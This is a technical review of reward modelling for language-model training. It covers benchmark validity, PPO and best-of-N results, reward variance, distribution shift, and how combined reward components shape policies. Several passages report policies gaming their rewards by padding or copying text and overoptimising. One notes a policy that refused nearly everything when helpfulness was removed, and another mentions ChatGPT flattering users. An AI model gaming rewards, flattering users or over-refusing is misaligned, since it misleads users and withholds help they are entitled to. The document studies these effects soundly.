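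Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 sampling to see whether the scores predict how well a reward model picks responses. For each prompt, Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses, each reward model picked one, and the team graded the picks. Tulu 3 8B SFT is an open model that the Allen Institute for AI made from Llama 3.1 8B by supervised fine-tuning. The prompts came from seven tests of math, coding, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

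The correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, so benchmark scores account for about three-quarters of the variation in those results. But a small lead on the benchmark is weak evidence that a reward model will do better on the best-of-16 tests. One reward model that scored 60.0 on the benchmark reached 53.6 on those tests, while another that scored 68.7 reached 52.4.

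Using a fairly weak generator also strengthened the relationship. The team tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 responses from these models were correct that the choice of reward model mattered less. The relationship will probably be weaker for a developer who samples from a much better model.

One reason the benchmark succeeds here is that best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, which is also what most of the benchmark measures. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but not always for reinforcement learning.

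### Training a policy with PPO

For the second test, Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against 17 of their own reward models, using prompts from the Tulu preference data. They averaged each policy's results over nine tasks and kept its best checkpoint. The starting model averaged 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
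|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu data, in some cases with Skywork data added | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on Skywork data alone | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on Tulu data, in some cases with Skywork data added | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

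The benchmark identified the very bad reward models. Above a score of about 50, a higher score made no visible difference to the policies trained with the nine models in the first row. The best policy came from the second-lowest scorer in that row, though its lead was so small that it could easily be chance.

The three models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but gave the three worst PPO results outside the reversed-label group. The top scorer raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. All three also came first on the original RewardBench, so checking a second benchmark would not have revealed the problem. Yet when used for best-of-16 selection among responses from the same model that PPO then trained, these three gave the best results of the 17.

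Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should share a lineage. "Lineage" has a narrow meaning in this experiment, because Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their fine-tuning. The team tested only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, and none from an unrelated family such as Qwen. All three mismatched models also had the same base, so the evidence for a general rule is weak.

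A difference in how widely the scores spread could also contribute to the gap. The team repeated the runs with the KL coefficient lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. But lowering the coefficient by that amount has the same effect as multiplying every score by about 1.5, so the test doesn't rule out a larger mismatch in scale.

The levelling off is better established. Ivison, Wang and colleagues also found it in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), using an older 13-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 2. They trained reward models of two sizes, on UltraFeedback alone or on a larger mixture of data.

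| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Policy's average after PPO | Grade-school math after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The mixture raised the smaller reward model's RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the policy trained with that model was slightly worse. Only the 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback improved the policy's average score, mostly by raising its math scores.

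The tests may miss some differences between policies. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, scores for factual knowledge hardly changed with any of them. An average that includes such tests will change little even if users would notice a difference in the answers.

The choice of prompts also affected the results. With prompts from the math test's training set, the larger reward models raised the policy's accuracy from 46% to as much as 62%. The small UltraFeedback model did worse with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. This fits the later result for the two Tulu-based models trained on Skywork data alone, which had to score answers to prompts unlike those in their training data.

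### Labeling pairs for DPO

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to predict what happens after training. One part has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on responses from 20 models. The other has 2,555 questions with checkable answers and 32 responses to each, all from the same language model, so a reward model can't score well by recognizing a stronger model's style.

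LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes how the team tested its predictions. Nine reward models each chose among the same 16 responses that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to each of 8,000 prompts. The team turned each reward model's choices into preference pairs and used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each set. It then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena alongside three unmodified models, and visitors cast 12,190 votes.

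The middle columns below cover only hard prompts. The first gives the share of individual votes that the reward model matched, and the second gives the correlation between its ranking of the 20 language models and the voters' ranking.

| Reward model | Votes matched | Ranking correlation | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
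| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| *Llama before DPO* | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Accuracy on individual votes best predicted the final order, while correlation with voters' ranking of the models predicted almost nothing. Skywork-Gemma, for example, ranked the 20 models almost exactly as voters did because its mistakes on single answers averaged out over thousands of comparisons. But DPO trains on single answers, so those mistakes end up in the training data.

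A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. LMArena suggests that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Among the questions with checkable answers, math was the most useful subject for predicting the outcome. Higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse outcomes here.

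With only nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96. The team also compared dozens of combinations of metric and subject, some of which will look good by luck. The best predictor used votes from the same website that supplied the final ranking, so it may work less well for a product with different users.

The differences between policies were modest as well. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst, which on Arena's scale means it would win about 56% of votes against it. Four of the nine reward models, including the one with 340 billion parameters, did not improve Llama.

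Coming from the same model family as the policy gave a reward model no obvious advantage in this test. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B shares the policy's Llama 3.1 8B family and brought no improvement, while InternLM2-7B, from an unrelated family, came third. The reward models labeled a fixed set of responses once, so the test did not cover scoring a policy as it changes during training.

### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

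Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, and reinforcement learning depends on them. Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt, each 25% of the time:

| Response | True quality | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.1 |

Model 1 orders all six pairs correctly. Model 2 reverses B and C, so its accuracy is five out of six. If each response has its own adjustable weight, one policy-gradient step of size 1 raises the probability of A to 25.2% with model 1 and to 27.6% with model 2. Average true quality rises more than ten times as much with the less accurate model.

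More training doesn't fully close the gap with a KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy for model 1 gives response A only 33% of the time, compared with 95% for model 2.

Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity *reward variance*, the average squared difference between a response's score and the mean score for the policy's responses to that prompt. Here it is 0.0005 for model 1 and 0.085 for model 2. They prove that raising the expected reward by a given amount takes time at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this lower bound ten times larger.

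Multiplying all of model 1's scores by 13 would fix this example. It wouldn't help a reward model whose scores already vary widely, but mostly on text the policy never generates. GRPO's rescaling does enlarge the small gaps between scores, along with any errors in them.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy using several substitute reward models. They made one by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate, but it improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only about 60 to 66% of the policy's response pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the imperfect models worked better than ArmoRM. With longer training, the imperfect models lost their advantage as true quality stopped rising and sometimes fell.

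In the same experiment, choosing a reward model by its score on a benchmark of other models' responses would have meant choosing the wrong one. The five reward models differed in how much of their training data came from the policy being trained. The one trained on none of the policy's responses was the most accurate of the five on stored UltraFeedback responses (76.2%) and the least accurate on the policy's own (58.7%). The one trained entirely on the policy's responses scored 63.0% on the UltraFeedback responses and 66.0% on the policy's own.

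After one pass of training, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of −0.51 with accuracy on the stored responses, 0.83 with reward variance, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed model, which the team built to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful in general.

High variance isn't enough either. The team also trained several policies against four public reward models. The least accurate one had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own score, without a matching rise in true quality. Which of the four reward models worked best depended on the policy, so no single ranking could have been right for every policy.

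### When the policy moves away from the training data

The best-of-16 results show that the Llama-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment could rank the starting policy's responses very well. Either their scores for those responses were too close together, or the models became unreliable as PPO changed the policy. The second explanation is a case of *distribution shift*, in which a model has to judge data unlike its training data.

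*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyzes how this happens during training. A reward model that can't represent people's preferences perfectly will fit them best on the kind of responses it was trained on most, which came from the starting model. As the policy changes, it produces more of the responses that the reward model fits badly. Even unlimited labels on the starting model's responses wouldn't solve this.

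Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. With $\pi_1$ as the starting model and $\pi_i$ as the current policy, the weight for a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the policy has become three times as likely to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times as much. For long responses, these ratios can be so large that a few pairs would dominate the training. The team therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which reduces a weight of a trillion to about 1.03.

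After three rounds of this method, a small policy's summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, with a larger reward model as the judge. The method also beat ordinary PPO or GRPO in the team's five other combinations of model and task.

However, the reweighting may explain only part of the improvement. After each round, the team also started measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Weights so close to 1 would be expected to have only a modest effect.

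The method is also hard to apply to a reused reward model. It requires the original preference pairs and each response's probability under the model that wrote it. Most teams can't calculate those probabilities for a dataset like UltraFeedback, which includes responses from commercial models.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, start with a released reward model, feed it the policy's internal activations alongside the text, and update a small part of it after every training step. The responses it scored highest and lowest for each prompt become a new preference pair, so nobody has to supply labels. With a Skywork model built on Llama, this raised accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. The resulting policies also had higher win rates than those trained against the unmodified Skywork model.

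Distribution shift fits one of Malik and colleagues' results better than the other. The Tulu preference data includes responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT itself, so the reward models trained only on Skywork data had not been trained on either the prompts or the policy's style. But one Llama-based reward model was trained only on the Tulu data, and the policy trained with it still reached only 56.4. Several successful models used the same data, so the difference must come from the initial weights. A reward model that starts from the policy's weights may more accurately score the text that the policy drifts towards, though the experiment doesn't test this directly. Developers also often initialize PPO's value model from the reward model, so a poor match with the policy would then affect both.

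### Reusing the recipe instead of the checkpoint

Malik and colleagues recommend that teams training a policy "take the recipe" of a leading reward model instead of downloading its weights. That means training a new reward model with the same preference data and settings, but starting from a checkpoint in the policy's own lineage.

Their results support this for PPO on Tulu. With both preference datasets, the reward model built on Tulu scored 67.9 on the benchmark, while the best one built on Llama Instruct scored 72.9. Yet the policy trained against the Tulu-based reward model averaged 60.4, compared with 54.5 for the other. The retraining didn't have to be done especially well, since a Tulu-based reward model that scored only 49.8 on the benchmark produced an equally good policy.

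Two results from 2026 show that a reward model can work even when it comes from a different model family than the policy. Chang and colleagues used a reward model built on Qwen to improve win rates on open-ended prompts for Rufus-Air, whose policy came from the GLM family. In Huang and colleagues' baseline runs, the unmodified Llama-based Skywork reward model raised a Qwen policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.5% to 21.9%. The same reward model raised a Llama policy's win rate from 22.9% to 28.4%, a slightly smaller gain even though both models were based on Llama.

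Neither team trained a second reward model from the policy's own lineage, so both might have gained more by following the advice. They also used algorithms that compare several responses to the same prompt and don't use a value model, as PPO does. Both reported gains in chat win rates, whereas Malik and colleagues averaged scores across nine tasks. A mismatched reward model could make answers more appealing to a judge while barely improving the skills those tasks measure.

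The recipe is available only if the developer has released the preference data, and retraining on a new base model also changes the preferences the reward model inherits from its base. There is little reason to retrain for best-of-N sampling, where Malik and colleagues consider the benchmark a reasonable way to choose a released model.

A team that has to train against a released reward model can first test it on several responses from its own policy to each of a few hundred training prompts. People label some pairs of responses, and the team checks how often the reward model agrees with them and how far apart its scores are. The team can then do a short training run with each of the two or three best candidates and judge the resulting policies by something other than the reward model. This would reveal a failure like the one with Llama Instruct before the team starts a full run.

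## What changes when one reward component is removed, replaced or reweighted?

Developers often build a reward from several components, such as a helpfulness score and a safety score. When they remove one, the policy usually gets worse at whatever that component measured, and its answers may also become much longer or shorter. Changing a component's weight can have a large effect or almost none, depending on how widely its scores vary and how easily the policy can raise them.

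### Adding scores that have different units

The usual way to combine components is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

Suppose response X scores 2 for helpfulness and a classifier gives it a 0.1 probability of being safe, while response Y scores 1 and gets a probability of 0.9. With both weights set to 1, X has the higher total reward, at 2.1 compared with 1.9 for Y.

The developer then replaces the probability with the same classifier's log-odds, which are −2.2 for X and 2.2 for Y. Y now wins by 3.2 to −0.2. The responses and the classifier are the same, but the safety gap has grown from 0.8 to 4.4 while the helpfulness gap is still 1. Y wins when the safety weight is above 1.25 with probabilities, but with log-odds the weight only has to be above 0.23. A developer who copies a weight from someone else's recipe therefore also needs to know the units of the score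 it multiplies.

The table shows which changes matter. The PPO column describes the policy that ideal training would produce, and the GRPO column describes standard GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Change to the scores | Best-of-N | PPO with a KL penalty | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single reward** | | | |
| Add a constant | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply by 10 | No effect | Same as dividing β by 10 | No effect |
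| Replace probabilities with log-odds | No effect | Changes the policy | Changes the policy |
| **Weighted sum** | | | |
| Add a constant to one component | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply every component by 10 | No effect | Same as dividing β by 10 | No effect |
| Multiply one component by 10 | Can change the winner | Changes the policy | Changes the policy |
| Replace one component's probabilities with log-odds | Can change the winner | Changes the policy | Changes the policy |

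Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if each response receives it once. If a reward model scores every sentence and the program adds up the scores, adding a point to each score rewards writing more sentences.

### Three rewards for answering questions

Wu and colleagues, who used Perspective to make GPT-2 less toxic, also ran an early test of what each component contributes. They fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model by today's standards, to answer questions using Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. Workers marked the errors in the starting model's answers, and the team used these labels to train three reward models:

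- The relevance model gives each part of a sentence +1, or −1 if it finds the part irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Commas and semicolons separate the parts.
- The factuality model gives each sentence +1, or −1 if it finds a claim that is wrong or that the passages don't support.
- The completeness model gives the whole answer one score. The team trained it on pairs in which one answer left out less than the other.

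The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The team trained the policy with PPO and a KL penalty, then repeated the training with each component removed in turn. Every figure below is an average of three runs. Rouge measures how much the model's wording overlaps with a human-written answer.

| Reward | Parts rated relevant | Sentences rated factual | Completeness score | Rouge | Average length |
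|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 43.1 | 97 |
| All three components | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 44.3 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 38.5 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 43.2 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 43.6 | 94 |

The paper doesn't state the unit of length, but it is probably tokens, because the team capped answers at a length of 200 in the same training setup. An average of 179 would then mean that many answers reached the cap.

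Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, because copying irrelevant text was no longer penalized. Under the reward weights, a copied sentence with three irrelevant parts gets 0.5 for factuality, since the passage supports it, and loses 0.3 for each irrelevant part, for a total of −0.4. Without the relevance reward, the same sentence gets 0.5 and may also raise the completeness score.

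Without the factuality reward, the policy gave short, direct answers and made more things up. The share of sentences rated factual fell below its level before training. One answer put the cost of raising the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia at about $2 billion, but the passage gave that figure for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

Removing the completeness reward had the mildest effect. Answers were concise and factual but left out relevant background. The completeness score was still higher than before training, perhaps because the factuality reward also trained the policy to draw on the passages.

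A much smaller change to the weights also affected length. On a separate test set, lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.3 raised the average length from 75 to 99, and lowering the weight to 0.2 raised the length to 110. The share of parts rated relevant fell from 63.7% to 42.5%, while the share of sentences rated factual rose from 76.0% to 86.0%. The team read 30 examples and found this trade-off in 24 of them.

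These scores come from the same reward models that trained the policy, so a high score may partly reflect overoptimisation. The version with the highest completeness score, for instance, also had the lowest Rouge score. The drop in a removed component's score is more trustworthy, because the policy was no longer training against that reward model. But the three reward models matched held-out human labels only 70% to 78% of the time. Human raters compared the full version with other methods but did not rate the versions with a component missing. The changes in length are the firmest result, because length is measured without the reward models.

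### What happens in newer models

Recent experiments mostly show the same pattern. The closest parallel is from Meta, where Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long factual answers. A program splits each answer into $T$ claims and counts the number $F$ that web search results support. The reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, B$$

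The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. The relevance component, $B$, is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer over one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over six sets of questions, with μ set to 0.1 wherever the relevance component is present.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the starting model |
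|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

As in 2023, removing the relevance component led to answers with more true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed facts about immigration law.

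Raising λ to 0.1 brought the problem back even with the relevance component still included. Going from 30 to 60 supported claims adds about 0.007 to the reward when λ is 0.01 and about 0.07 when it is 0.1. The larger bonus is close to the 0.1 that the policy receives for beating the starting model's answer.

The grading in this experiment was less circular than in Wu and colleagues' work, because GPT-4o judged the final win rates while a much smaller Llama model had supplied the relevance reward. The final fact checks used the same general method as the training reward, though with different models, and no people checked the results.

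*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tried to reproduce the work with about a tenth of the training. The first run accidentally left out the relevance component, and a second run that included it behaved the same way. In the second run, the component contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of roughly 0.3. However, a component's influence depends more on how much it varies between responses than on its average, which the training algorithm subtracts. A bonus of 0.1 that the policy earns 30% of the time averages 0.03 but has a standard deviation of about 0.05.

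The reward hardly rose in the first run, so we can learn little from it about what the relevance component does over a full training run. Even with the component, about 36% of the biographies were padded with true but irrelevant claims, and biographies with more of these claims tended to get higher rewards. Models trained with other methods padded their long answers about as often, so this reward was probably not the original cause of the padding.

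Amatya and colleagues also point out that the precision term alone rewards detail. An answer whose only claim is supported earns 0.5, while one with 30 supported claims out of 30 earns 0.97. This may be why answers became more detailed even when λ was zero.

Changing one number in a reward component can matter as much as removing the component. *KnowRL* (2025) trained models on short factual questions with a reward of +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for admitting ignorance. If the policy has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $3p - 1$ on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns only when $p$ is above two-thirds. *KnowRL* then changed the reward for admitting ignorance to −1. This gave answering the higher average reward whenever the policy had any chance of being right, and the rate of wrong answers rose significantly.

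The safety experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* fits the pattern too, since the policy refused nearly everything when the reward left out helpfulness.

*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) used a reward with four components for analyzing arguments: correct answers, attribution, format and faithfulness. Removing the reward for correct answers lowered accuracy on all four tasks, in one case from 68.8% to 7.5%. But removing the faithfulness reward raised accuracy at detecting claims from 84.8% to 99.0%, so a component can evidently interfere with the main task.

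Some apparent gains are misleading. Removing either the attribution or the faithfulness reward raised accuracy at detecting evidence from 71.0% to 99.5%, but lowered the F1 score, which can show when a model is ignoring rare labels, from 43.2 to 33.3. A model would get these same scores if it gave every example the same label, out of three possible labels, and that label was correct 99.5% of the time.

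### Replacing one component with a near copy

Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments showed that results can depend heavily on the choice of reward model when it supplies the whole reward. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) tested a much smaller change. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter text-and-image model on three kinds of prompts (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model, then repeated the run with the same data and settings but a slightly modified safety reward model. Results shifted noticeably on several safety and values benchmarks.

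Xu argues that a small change in reward can abruptly change a policy because many responses are nearly tied for the highest reward. Suppose two responses score 1.00 and 0.99, and a small change to one component raises the second to 1.01. A policy that always gives the best-scoring response switches completely from the first to the second. Xu proves that a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random removes such jumps. A KL penalty also removes them in the exact solution. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, if both responses start equally likely, the probability of the first falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%.

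The theory shows that sudden jumps are possible, but the experiment is weaker evidence that they caused the shift. Xu describes the modification only as slight and compares one run of each version. Ziegler and colleagues' experiments suggested that even two runs with identical rewards can give different results.

### When lowering a weight does almost nothing

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that lowering a reward component's weight often doesn't make it less important. The team at NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on math problems with two rewards, one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, 85.6% of the model's answers to AIME problems exceeded the limit. With equal weights, GRPO cut this to 2.1%, but accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%.

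Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length to 0.75 and then 0.5 to recover some accuracy, but the share of overlong AIME answers moved by no more than 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. In their view, the policy learns to shorten its answers first at almost any weight because that is much easier than solving a hard problem.

The remedy was to give the length point only to correct answers. With the plain sum and equal weights, a short wrong answer and a long correct answer both score 1. With the condition, a short wrong answer scores 0, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer 2. This raised accuracy on AIME to 53.3% with GRPO, while 29.2% of answers were too long. With the condition in place, lowering the weight on length made overlong answers steadily more common, as expected.

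### Normalizing each reward separately

When GRPO is applied to a weighted sum of rewards, it divides the total by a single standard deviation. *Decomposer* (2026) explains that a widely varying component can then dominate, even if the developer gave the others substantial weights. In the NVIDIA team's experiments on calling software tools, for example, the reward for a correct call ranged from −3 to 3, while the reward for correct formatting was 0 or 1.

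*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a different problem, which occurs when reward components conflict. If one score falls by about as much as another rises, the totals are almost equal, and GRPO magnifies the small differences that remain.

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalizes each component within the group of responses before adding them:

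$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A = \sum_k w_k A_k$$

A final step rescales the results across the whole batch, so that adding more components doesn't make the updates larger.

In a group of only X and Y from the first example, X gets +1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, and Y gets the reverse, whether the safety score is a probability or a log-odds value. The two responses tie at equal weights, and any extra weight on safety gives Y the higher total. Multiplying a component by 10 no longer has any effect. In larger groups, switching to log-odds can still matter because it changes the spacing between scores.

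*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO applied to summed rewards can't distinguish between responses with the same total, such as one that earns 1 and 0 on two components and one that earns 0 and 1. Normalizing each component separately generally can. Whether this is an advantage depends on the developer's aims, because responses with equal totals should be treated equally if the weighted sum expresses what the developer wants.

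Separate normalization can also exaggerate trivial differences. If X and Y scored 1.01 and 1.00 for helpfulness, X would still get +1 and Y −1, which would cancel out the large gap in safety.

GDPO modestly outperformed GRPO in the tool-calling experiments. Averaged over five runs, it raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the gains were 1.7 and 0.6 percentage points. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO didn't work as a simpler fix, because the smaller model never learned the format.

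GDPO's advantage over GRPO was larger on the hardest math problems. With the conditional length reward, GDPO reached 57.7% accuracy on AIME, and 12.3% of its answers were too long. Both results were better than GRPO's, and GDPO was also more accurate than the untrained model. On easier tests with the plain length reward, the two methods were about equally accurate.

The team also tested adding a component. For coding problems, a third reward, for programs that run without errors, reduced bugs on all four benchmarks. With GDPO, the bug rate on CodeContests fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of test cases passed fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points on every benchmark. With GRPO, that share rose on three of the four, so an extra component doesn't always reduce performance on the others.

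### Setting limits instead of weights

With a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of danger. In 2023, Dai and colleagues proposed Safe RLHF, which sets a limit on harm instead. It uses one model to score reward $r$ and another to score cost $c$, meaning harm, and looks for the policy with the highest average reward whose average cost stays within a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

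The developer trains the policy to maximize $\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)$ and adjusts λ during training. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit $d$, which gives safety more weight, and falls when the average cost is below it. The developer therefore chooses an acceptable level of harm, and the weight is set during training. Multiplying the costs and the limit by 10 makes no difference in principle, because λ settles at a tenth of its former value.

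Adding a constant to the costs changes which policies meet the limit. Dai and colleagues had annotators label individual responses as safe or unsafe, and trained the cost model so that a cost of zero marks the boundary between the two.

The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can meet it while still giving many unsafe answers. Suppose the cost is the negative of the safety log-odds, so the unsafe response X has a cost of 2.2 and Y has a cost of −2.2. With a limit of zero and no KL penalty, the best policy gives X half the time. Lowering the limit to −2 cuts this to about 4%.

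Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53% to 2.5% on the team's test prompts, and people also rated the final model more helpful. The team tried balancing helpfulness and harmlessness with fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 instead. With extreme weights, the model did well on one goal but poorly on the other, and moderate weights still gave worse results than Safe RLHF's constraint on harm.

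Other developers apply a limit to each response. The Qwen3Guard experiment, for example, caps an unsafe answer's score at −10, however helpful the answer is. The cap's effect depends on the helpfulness model's zero point. If a developer swapped in a model that scores ordinary good answers at about −12, the cap would rarely affect scores, and unsafe answers would score as well as safe ones.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's *safe-completions* method, which combines a helpfulness score with a safety score so that unsafe content gets zero reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless answer gets little. Multiplying the two scores has this effect if neither can be negative. With a raw Bradley-Terry score of −2 for helpfulness, a safety score of 0.9 would give −1.8 and a safety score of 0.1 would give −0.2, so the less safe answer would get the higher reward.

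A developer can also avoid combining the scores. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used OpenAI's moderation service to score responses to harmful prompts and a general reward model to score responses to harmless and ambiguous ones. This balanced safety and avoiding unnecessary refusals better than using the general reward model for everything. However, someone has to sort the prompts first, and borderline cases may matter a lot. In a further run, Xu removed about 200 prompts that people had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal, and the benchmark results shifted again.

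### Averaging reward models or policies

An ensemble combines several reward models that are all supposed to measure the same thing. In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_M$:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m r_m, \qquad \min_m r_m, \qquad \frac{1}{M}\sum_m r_m - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_m)$$

The second and third are cautious: a response gets a high score only if every model rates it highly, or if the models largely agree. In a simulation like Gao and colleagues', with a large reward model standing in for people and a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, the cautious versions almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-N sampling and improved final quality by up to 70% over a single reward model. With PPO, they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

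Taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores requires the scores to have a common zero. If one model scores every response five points lower than the others, the minimum is nearly always that model's score and the rest have no influence. An ensemble also can't correct errors that all its members share, which is a particular risk when they have the same base model. Zhang and colleagues found that one weak member can worsen the result in best-of-N sampling.

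Averaging can also take place after training. In rewarded soups, a method that Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, the developer trains a separate policy on each reward from the same starting model, then averages the policies' weights:

$$\theta = \sum_k \lambda_k\, \theta_k, \qquad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1$$

The developer can try a different balance between the rewards without further training by changing the $\lambda_k$, whereas a weighted sum needs a new training run for each balance.

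The exact solution for KL-penalized training suggests why this might work. Averaging the log-probabilities of two ideal policies, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the ideal policy for the average of their rewards. At β = 1, if X and Y start equally likely, a policy trained only on helpfulness produces X 73% of the time, and one trained only on the safety log-odds produces it 1% of the time. Averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling gives X a probability of about 15%, the same as training on half of each reward.

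Averaging the weights of neural networks trained on different rewards only approximates training one network on a weighted sum of those rewards. The approximation can fail if training moves the policies' weights too far apart, so the policies need a common starting point. In Ramé and colleagues' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the averaged policies achieved trade-offs between rewards close to those from separate training runs on weighted sums.

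## What have changed reward components done in deployed models?

OpenAI has publicly attributed two unwanted behaviors in ChatGPT, flattering users and mentioning goblins, at least partly to the reward. OpenAI was explaining its own product and did not publish a training run in which only the reward changed, so its accounts are weaker evidence about causes than experiments that remove one component at a time. However, they cover much larger systems than those experiments do.

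### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

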